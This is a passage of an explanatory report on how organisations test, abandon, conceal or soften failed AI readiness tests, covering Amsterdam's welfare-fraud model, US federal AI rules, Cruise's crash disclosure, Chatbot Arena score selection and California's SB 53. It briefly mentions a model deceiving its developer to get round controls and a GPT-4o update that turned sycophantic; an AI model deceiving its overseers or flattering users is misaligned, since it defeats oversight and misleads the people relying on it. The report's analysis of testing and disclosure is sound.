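In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot tested whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

The model failed on both. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) likewise reports that the model passed its tests after some adjustment and then failed in real use.

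The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports attributes them to the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice. The cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low for real applicants, and the city could have raised it.

Chance may explain part of the gap between men and women in Amsterdam's pilot. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 per cent, also a 22 per cent difference, an unbiased model would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. A city running such a pilot should decide beforehand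 how wide a gap would end it and how many applications it needs to detect one. Amsterdam chose its measure of fairness in advance but does not seem to have set such a limit.

The pilot also gave the city no good way to compare the model's biases with those of the old selection process, which Lighthouse says the model fully replaced. MIT Technology Review, however, describes staff reviewing the same applications as the model.

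De Koning, a member of the team, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, after spending roughly €500,000 of its own money and €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

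The city was right to stop the live pilot, because the people at risk were poor and had not agreed to take part, and the city had no sign of a benefit to set against the harm. But stopping did not remove bias from the welfare office. Berkers, a data scientist who had worked for the city, pointed out that the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

The city could have gone back to testing on past applications instead of abandoning the model. Its earlier test of that kind had no consequences for anyone, and a new one could have tried a higher cut-off and looked for the source of the new bias. A year of such testing would have been easier to defend than another year of live use. It would not have satisfied Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, who thought it wrong in principle to judge people's future behaviour from past data. No readiness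 test could have settled that objection, so the city needed to answer it before building anything. But members of the city council first heard of the pilot in the month it was due to start.

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, now marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model is fairer than the old process and better than staff at choosing what to investigate.

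### The US rule for federal agencies

US federal agencies have a general rule about when to stop using an AI system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies, issued it in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output serves as a basis for decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. If such a system does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

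The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that much of this, including the waiver option, comes from the Biden administration's earlier memorandum. An agency can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. It must report the waiver publicly and justify it, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*.

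This puts the burden of proof on the agency. An accurate system may still have to stop because nobody tested it or set up an appeal process. However, the rule does not apply to AI in national security systems, and it gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by a faulty system cannot rely on the memorandum in court. The memorandum also instructs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

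Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 of them what they had done and examined their published lists of AI uses. Their responses varied a good deal:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stopped or withdrew systems | Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. The State Department retired one. Labor paused or ended any use that fell short |
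| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | The Department of Energy did this with two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records system |
| Left requirements unfinished | NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use. The State Department's two remaining ones listed no appeal process |
| Used a waiver | The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos |
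| Published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services |

The best evidence that the rule had some effect comes from Veterans Affairs. The department filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and pulled back four. The published lists do not show whether those four worked badly or only lacked the paperwork.

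Reclassifying a system is the easiest way to avoid the requirements for high-impact uses, because each agency decides for itself which uses are high-impact. A system for managing records may well belong in the lower category. But an agency that changes a system's label around the deadline should explain what was wrong with the old one, just as it should when it changes a threshold after a failed test. According to FedScoop, the agencies' 2025 compliance plans had already shown that they were at very different stages with high-impact uses.

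The missing updates matter more. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations, and a wrong match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that a government shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline. But under the rule, a system does not automatically shut off when an agency misses the deadline.

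### Why companies abandon AI projects

Companies rarely publish failed tests and have little reason to write up a project that never launched. To find abandoned systems, Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for signs that somebody had suspended or withdrawn a system, and found 91 real cases. They also surveyed practitioners. The 28 usable responses included 12 accounts of abandoned systems and five of systems that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned.

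The two sets of cases look very different:

| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Abandoned systems in the survey (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected | 45 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 6 |

Most cases had more than one reason, and a poor model was seldom the whole explanation in either the survey or the public incidents. In the survey, 11 of the 12 abandoned systems had problems in development, but only one respondent blamed development alone. That category also covers much more than the model, including data that nobody could label. In the public incidents, problems in development played a part in only about a quarter of the cases.

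The difference between the columns probably reflects how the cases came to light. Journalists and campaigners report systems that harm people, and 85 per cent of the public cases ended after deployment. Practitioners also know about projects that ended without publicity because the money ran out or buying a product was cheaper. A dozen volunteers are too few to give a reliable rate for companies in general. The figures above come from the study's tables, which differ slightly from the counts in its text.

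Most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to continue, which helps explain why some problems surfaced so late. One team realized that a colleague's method was not scientifically rigorous only when it evaluated its model. In one of the cases that went ahead against a practitioner's advice, the practitioner had warned about invented answers, but the client wanted an AI product first.

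Organisations also revive systems they have abandoned. Uber suspended its driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. The hiring firm HireVue dropped facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to try again with more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend writing down the conditions for reviving a project, which would also help prevent a later team from repeating the same failure.

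### What surveys count as failure

Surveys of AI projects produce much bigger numbers, but they measure different things:

- Prasad, in *Why most AI deployments fail*, repeats a claim from the trade publication CMSWire that 89 per cent of AI investments brought minimal or no returns. This counts financial results.
- Chappidi and Singh cite an IBM survey in which only 25 per cent of chief executives reported returns on AI, and reports that only 16 per cent of AI initiatives had spread across the whole enterprise. A tool that works well in one department would count as a failure by the second measure.
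- S&P Global found in 2025 that 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives that year. This counts companies, whatever their reasons.
- *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous for the claim that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It also reported that 20 per cent of organisations had piloted custom-built tools and 5 per cent had put them into production. By that count, one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to production.

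None of these figures measures how often systems fail readiness tests. A system can pass every test and still earn nothing because customers don't want it. A pilot that ends after six weeks because the system missed its target may have saved the company a lot of money, yet most of these surveys would count it as a failure. The figures don't identify causes either, so Prasad's 89 per cent cannot support the argument that the main problem is leadership rather than technology.

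### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple advertised a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, that then failed to meet the standard for release. Apple announced the new version in June 2024 and promoted it alongside the iPhone 16 that autumn. The assistant would draw on a user's messages, emails and apps to answer questions and carry out tasks. In March 2025 Apple postponed it, saying it expected to release the features "in the coming year", and withdrew a television advertisement.

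Bloomberg reported then that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. Even at 80 per cent, someone making five requests a day would see about one failure a day. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the first version of the underlying design could not reach the quality customers expected, so the company had moved to a second. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the new Siri.

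Apple was right to hold the product back, and the delay itself harmed few people. Its mistake was advertising features before it had established that they were reliable. Some buyers of the phone sued for false advertising. Advertising is hard to take back, so a company should apply its readiness test before the campaign as well as before the release. Otherwise its reputation will already depend on the result, which makes it harder to report a failure honestly.

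### What makes it harder to stop

Waymo and Amsterdam needed simulations, or tests whose results affected no one, more than Apple did before any live trial, because live trials could do harm they couldn't reverse. If Waymo's software causes a collision, restoring an earlier version won't undo it. Amsterdam could pay a benefit it had wrongly held up, but it couldn't undo a distressing home visit. Apple could delay Siri without exposing anyone to it.

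The people at risk also differ in how much pressure they can apply. Apple's customers could sue, complain loudly or buy another phone. A welfare applicant cannot apply to a different city, and may not know that a model flagged the application. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from driverless taxis. Pressure to stop can also come from critics, who would have blamed Groot Wassink far more readily for a biased algorithm than for biased caseworkers. Abandoning the model was therefore safer for him than for some applicants.

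Money already spent also creates pressure, in this case to carry on. People put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, described in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at an invented company. Half first chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, then learned whether it had done well or badly. The other half read that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

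Students who had chosen a division themselves and learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. One of those groups had inherited the same bad result, so the larger sum came from having made the first choice rather than from a struggling division's need for money. The experiment used students and imaginary money, so it does not show how strong the effect is in a real company, where careers and salaries are also at stake.

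The sensible rule is to ignore money already spent and compare the remaining cost with the expected benefit. Suppose another year of work on a model like Smart Check would cost €100,000 and have a 30 per cent chance of producing something worth €250,000. The expected benefit is €75,000, which is less than the cost, so the city should stop, whether it has already spent €5,000 or €535,000. If the chance of success were 50 per cent, the expected benefit would be €125,000 and the city should continue.

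Staw's result suggests that the person who approved a project should not be the only one to estimate that chance after a failed test. Someone who did not choose the project can make the estimate, or the organisation can write down before the pilot what result would end it. Waymo's procedure gives only part of this protection, because Waymo sets its targets in advance but the same Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

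## Why organisations hide or soften failed tests

As Staw's students showed, the manager who chose a project is a poor judge of whether to keep paying for it. Testers often have to report failed results to that same manager, and a tester who wants to stay on good terms may soften the report without lying. Other incentives affect what the organisation as a whole tells customers and regulators.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

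Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser that established it. Participants who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once. One group heard that there was very good news for him, and the other heard that it was very bad. When Lester walked in, nine people in the good-news group gave him the full message immediately, but only two in the bad-news group did. Others told him to phone home without saying whether the news was good or bad. Both groups felt equally responsible for telling him. Asking seems to help. According to a student summary, Behaviour Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), all but one participant passed the message on once Lester had prompted them.

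Researchers disagree about why organisations hide or soften failed tests, and different reasons call for different remedies. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked people to give test results to someone else. Those who believed the other person could see them were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally fast. Bond and Anderson concluded that people mainly want to avoid looking callous.

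Two studies suggest that people withhold bad news partly for reasons other than protecting their own image. In Dibble's *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), students imagined that they had seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend had asked about it. Their average reluctance to share it was 5.44 on a 7-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. This reluctance was tied much more closely to a fear of upsetting the friend than to a fear of blame. In a field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid sent on good news more often than bad, though they would never meet the person it was for.

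Fear for oneself probably matters more at work, where the recipient may control the messenger's pay. The fear is reasonable. The Psychologist describes 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard on how people see those who pass on bad news. People disliked the messengers even when the messengers plainly had no control over the news, as when a research assistant drew a losing number from a hat. A tester who reports a model's score is in much the same position. An anonymous channel should therefore help people who fear for themselves, but not those who keep quiet to spare their colleagues. GovAI mentions one such channel for Anthropic staff who suspect a breach of the company's safety policy.

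### Bad news about software projects

Research on troubled software projects comes closer to the situation of an AI team with a failed test. Mark Keil and three colleagues reviewed 14 such studies in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In one study, which examined the records of 56 experienced project managers, the managers wrote biased reports 60 per cent of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Over 40 per cent of the reports must therefore have made the project look better than it was. If a warning passed through three managers, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of softening it, it would reach the top intact only 22 per cent of the time.

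The Decision Lab cites a gap between engineers' and leaders' risk estimates at NASA. Engineers put the chance of a shuttle engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while NASA's leaders put it at 1 in 100,000. Four layers of management could produce that difference if each made the risk look four to five times smaller. But nobody traced the number as it passed through management, and the leaders may never have started from the engineers' estimate.

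*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government systems, found more bias on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. Carrier Management (2014), summarising the review by Keil and his colleagues, reports that the more powerful subordinates think a project's leader is, the less inclined they are to report accurately. This is a concern for AI developers, whose procedures commonly end with a decision by the chief executive.

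Auditors are supposed to get round this, but they feel the same pressure. For *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998), researchers interviewed 42 information systems auditors about one project each, and asked about 30 of them whether anyone had raised the alarm. In an earlier survey, auditors had largely agreed that reporting runaway projects was part of their job (an average of 4.13 out of 5). Yet one interviewee thought that telling an executive vice president to kill a favourite project would "probably be career suicide". Another had lost a job after raising the alarm and, with a house and a family, wouldn't do it again.

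Some auditors did report what they knew, but managers ignored them, which Keil calls the deaf effect. One wrote repeated reports until the company thanked the auditor over lunch and ended the arrangement. Others succeeded, including an audit manager who got a project cancelled by warning that the new system could crash the core of the business. That audit manager gave much of the credit to support from senior management. The interviewees had volunteered, and most had chosen to discuss a troubled project, so their accounts help explain how warnings fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

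Closer auditing can make reports worse. In *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) observed project teams that thought their auditors were unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and audited the teams more closely, which made the teams more defensive.

The evidence on what makes an individual speak up is mixed. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, ran an experiment that varied how much damage a failed project would do and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. In the theory behind the experiment, people who see something serious feel responsible for reporting it, which makes them less reluctant to do so. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly and got partly opposite results.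 People who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, and wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt. A company therefore can't assume that its staff will speak up because the stakes are high.

Senior leaders can also hear a warning and not pass it on. In March 2013, consultants warned about many of the problems that later crippled HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and some senior White House officials heard about their report in April. According to lawmakers, Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and barely worked for weeks.

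### How exceptions became normal before Challenger

Organisations can come to take bad news less seriously even when everybody reports it. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas. The accepted explanation was that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had broken the agency's rules and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

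The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice Situated Action and the Social Control of Organizations*, rejects that explanation. She interviewed participants and worked from an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to reconstruct decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. The supposed violations turned out to comply with NASA's rules. What she found instead was a cycle:

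1. A shuttle returned with booster damage that the engineers had not predicted, and they treated it as an increased risk.
2. They analysed the damage, traced it to some peculiarity of that flight and fixed it.
3. Having satisfied themselves with tests and calculations, they reclassified the problem as an acceptable risk and recommended flying again.
4. The next flights usually came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
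5. When damage recurred, they judged it against what they had already accepted.

Each decision looked sensible at the time, but together the decisions greatly widened the range of damage NASA would tolerate. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site that summarises her book, adds that knowledge was scattered across separate groups and that staff explained away unwelcome test results.

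The fifth step is the dangerous one. Suppose the county stops holding new versions of its call-sorting program to the limit of 2 misfiled calls in 1,000 and instead accepts any version no more than 20 per cent worse than the last. After eight such exceptions, it could be accepting 8.6 misfiled calls in 1,000, close to the 9 that made the program fail in the first place, even though no single increase looked large.

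Vaughan's critics think she lets the managers off too lightly. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that managers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had reversed their advice at NASA's urging and against the views of their own engineers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers advised against launching below 53°F, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in 1999 that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. Vaughan accepts that pressure to launch played a critical part, but denies that anyone meant to do wrong.

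The two accounts are compatible, because each is strongest on a different period. Normalisation explains why NASA kept flying for years with boosters that kept getting damaged. Power explains better why the engineers lost the argument on the night before the Challenger launch, although years of accepted damage had also left them without enough data to persuade anyone. An organisation needs to guard against both by comparing each result with the original threshold and giving people who object a way to delay the launch.

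*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues, without new data, that the same thing happens with AI, as errors become part of ordinary work before anyone recognises them as hazards. Among frontier developers, it could probably happen most easily with the "cannot rule out" finding. If several models in a row receive one and nothing terrible follows their release, staff may start to treat the finding as routine.

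### Why silence can give a firm away

An executive who distrusts a report can order another test, but customers and regulators often have only what the firm publishes and must decide how to interpret its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if everyone knows a firm has tested its product, customers will take its silence as a sign of a bad result.

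Suppose a safety test gives a score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, each equally likely. A firm may keep its score secret but cannot publish a false one, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every firm kept quiet, customers would pay the average, 50. A firm with 80 would rather publish and charge 80. Customers would then know that a silent firm had at most 60, and would pay the average of the remaining scores, 40. A firm with 60 would therefore publish too. Silent firms could then charge only 30, so a firm with 40 would also publish. Only the firm with 20 would have nothing to gain from publishing, and customers could infer its score anyway.

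This reasoning, known as unravelling, breaks down if the firm may not have tested. Ronald Dye analysed that case in 1985. Suppose half of all firms have no result, and customers can't tell them from firms that are hiding one. An untested product is worth 50 on average. If firms with 20 and 40 also stay silent, customers will pay a silent firm

(0.5 × 50 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 40) / (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 43

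A firm with a score of 40 now does better by keeping quiet, and a firm with 20 does much better. The price of silence depends on how common untested products are:

| Share of firms that have not tested | Scores worth hiding | Price for a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 29 |
| 50% | 20 and 40 | 43 |

Firms that hide bad results benefit at the expense of firms that have no results, whose products are worth 50 on average but sell for 43. Knowing that a firm had run the test would help customers even if they never saw the score, because they could then take the firm's silence as a sign of a bad score.

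The theory assumes that customers notice missing information and draw the right conclusion from it. Real customers often don't notice what a safety document leaves out, so silence is probably safer for AI developers than these figures imply. The theory also assumes that firms cannot lie, which is realistic only if someone can check their claims and punish false ones.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

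*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that requiring firms to publish every test result, the obvious remedy for concealment, can backfire.

Suppose the four scores are the same, but a firm doesn't know its score until it tests, the test costs 1, and customers can't see whether it has tested. If customers paid 50 for a silent firm's product and the firm had no duty to disclose, it could test in secret, publish a score of 60 or 80, and otherwise pretend it had never tested. That would bring in an average of 60. Customers understand this, so they assume the worst about a silent firm. The firm's best choice is then to test and publish, earning 50 on average, or 49 after paying for the test.

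Now suppose the law makes firms publish any test result they have, and they obey. If a firm publishes nothing, customers know it has not tested, so they no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result and pay 50. Testing would still earn the firm 50 on average, but it would cost 1. The firm therefore skips the test, and customers learn less than they did without the law.

A firm has even more reason to avoid testing if a bad score brings further losses. If a score of 20 also triggered a halt that cost the firm 40, testing would cost it another 10 on average. Requiring firms to test as well as publish removes the problem in this example, but a regulator then has to specify which test to run and how thorough it must be.

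Unlike the firm in the model, AI developers need many tests to build a product at all, so they are unlikely to stop testing altogether. A developer might instead avoid the one test whose result it would have to report, or call an early run exploratory so that it doesn't count.

### Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

A promise to pause also gives an organisation more to lose from a bad result. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that the commitment had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and Holden Karnofsky defended its reasoning. GovAI's analysts add that this incentive could have misled outsiders about the risk.

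A developer could play down evidence of a dangerous capability without anyone lying. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and the developer decides how to read it. Staff who know that one reading would stop the company's most important project can ask for another study, or give more weight to the tests in which the model didn't show the capability.

The record of declarations fits this argument quite well. Anthropic had already built its ASL-3 safeguards when it applied them to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on the same day that it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Both companies may have reached their findings honestly, but each did so when it no longer had to stop. Neither case therefore shows that a developer will declare a threshold crossed when doing so would force it to stop.

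One reply is that removing the commitment to pause also removes the reason to test carefully. A company that will carry on whatever it finds has less use for an exact result and can save money by running a less thorough test. Outsiders also have less reason to examine the test. Under a pause commitment, a rival, a journalist or an unhappy employee who showed that a model had crossed the threshold could claim that the company had to stop.

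Both effects could be real, so their sizes matter. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Under a pause commitment, thorough tests might reveal this 80 per cent of the time, but the company might admit it in only 40 per cent of those cases, so the public would be warned 32 per cent of the time. Without the commitment, less thorough tests might reveal it only 50 per cent of the time, but the company might admit it in 90 per cent of those cases, so the public would be warned 45 per cent of the time. On these invented figures, dropping the commitment produces more warnings but fewer halts, because the company can then publish a warning without halting the model.

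Accepting fewer halts in return for more warnings is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the warnings. Karnofsky's pessimism about regulation makes that trade look worse. The dilemma would be less severe if someone outside the company made and declared the finding, because the company could not then withhold it.

### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

The best-documented case of an AI company withholding damaging facts involved a crash rather than a readiness test, but the incentive was the same, because the facts could affect whether its cars stayed on the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

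Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they did not mention it. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The company's written report to federal safety officials also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

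The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Federal prosecutors judged the written report more harshly, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless permits |
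| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

The fines add up to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Fines that small could hardly deter a company by themselves. If hiding a fault were worth $50 million to a company, it would still profit after paying $2.1 million, even if the regulator were certain to find out. Losing the permits was much more serious, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited the cost and growing competition.

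Cruise's silence also made the original facts look worse. The human driver had caused the first impact, and regulators might have treated the dragging as a serious but correctable software fault. Because Cruise didn't disclose the dragging, they had to ask what else the company wasn't telling them.

### Private tests before one public score

A company can give a false impression by choosing which accurate test scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers often cite this ranking. Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

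Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result for the same reason that unrestricted retesting does. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. A rival that submitted one equally good model would look clearly worse. In practice the variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real, but nobody can tell how much without seeing the other 26 scores.

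The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was an experimental one, tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version, which later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but the site's operators said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

The operators disputed parts of the study, saying that they had published their pre-release testing policy and that any developer could use such testing. Open access would make the ranking fairer, but it would not correct the scores. If every developer published only the best of 27 scores, luck would make all the published scores too high, and readers would still mistake the inflated scores for better quality.

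Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and no developer's safety rules depend on its scores. Selecting scores in the same way would do more harm in a readiness test, where a lucky score could lead to the release of an unfit system.

### Five ways to avoid reporting a failed test

Cruise and Meta illustrate two forms of concealment. A developer can also choose a weak test, change what counts as failing, or avoid the test altogether. An outsider needs different evidence to detect each:

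| Form | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Cruise's report to federal officials | Original records or a witness |
| Selective reporting | The private variants on Chatbot Arena | A full list of the tests the company ran |
| Weak testing | A test too small or too easy to find the fault | Details of the method, or a stronger test by someone else |
| Redefining the threshold | Two US Energy Department systems that lost their high-impact label | Dated copies of the old and new rules |
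| Not testing | OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test before the GPT-4o update | A list of the tests that should have taken place |

These describe what an organisation did, and any of them except lying may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI said openly that it had not tested for sycophancy. The Energy Department may have been right about its two systems.

Redefinition is the easiest to detect, provided the rules are public. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's published framework and system card to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy and see which thresholds the company removed. Detecting a change doesn't show whether it was justified.

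Selective reporting is much harder to see, because the published results may all be accurate. Singh and colleagues could study it only because Chatbot Arena puts unreleased models in front of the public, which leaves traces. Most developers test on their own computers, where outsiders can't see the tests. Similarly, outsiders learned from Anthropic itself that it had paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

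Weak testing may be the most tempting form, since the company can truthfully report that the system passed a test. The county's unfit program, which misfiles 5.3 urgent calls in 1,000, would pass the original test on 1,000 calls about 10 per cent of the time. If the county tested it on 200 calls and allowed no errors, it would pass 35 per cent of the time, even though a limit of zero sounds stricter. An outsider who knew the number of calls could work this out. It takes more expertise to notice that the questions were too easy, or that the testers gave up too soon on trying to draw out a dangerous ability.

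Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that weak testing is built into developers' self-assessment. Developers want to launch, so they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible, and competition shortens the time for attacking it. Their testers are also mostly adult technical professionals, who may not think of what a child or a confused elderly person would do. Williams and Scurrell do not measure how often this happens, and OpenAI's tests of Astra did find faults, which the company published. The argument about who does the testing is stronger, because testers can overlook such behaviour even if they sincerely want to find faults.

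Outsiders can detect a missing test only if they know to expect it. Because a federal rule required an independent review, reporters could see that NASA had not completed one when the deadline for US agencies passed in April 2026. If nobody has identified a danger, no rule will require a test for it, and outsiders will not notice that the test is missing.

A lie is the hardest kind of concealment for an outsider to detect from the published document, but it usually leaves evidence inside the company. Many people at Cruise knew what had happened, and the car had recorded it. A lie about an AI evaluation would also tend to involve several people and a computer log, so it is risky where employees can report it safely and investigators can demand the records. Softened reports don't carry that risk. If three managers each make a failed test sound slightly better, the chief executive may sign a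 false statement in good faith, and an investigator won't find anyone who lied.

Preventing one form of concealment can also push a company towards another. Heavy penalties for lying give it more reason to report selectively, and a duty to publish every result gives it more reason to test weakly or not at all. A regulator that punishes only false statements may therefore receive accurate documents that contain little useful information.

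## Outside checks on failed tests

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Before then, no American law required either.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53's strictest rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

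The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might well cover a chief executive who publishes a result that three managers have each softened.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require the framework to be good, so the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to write one that promises little. Vague wording also helps, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

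SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A failed readiness test is not one of these incidents. The result may appear in the published summary if the developer releases the model, but if the developer only uses it internally, the result may appear only in the summaries to the state, which the public does not see.

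*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, to argue for stronger duties to share information. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of documented AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and consider it a severe underestimate, partly because the legal thresholds for reporting are so high. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI itself asked California in August to add rules to SB 53 to raise standards across the industry. The gap is still worth closing even if new rules might also cost OpenAI's smaller rivals relatively more.

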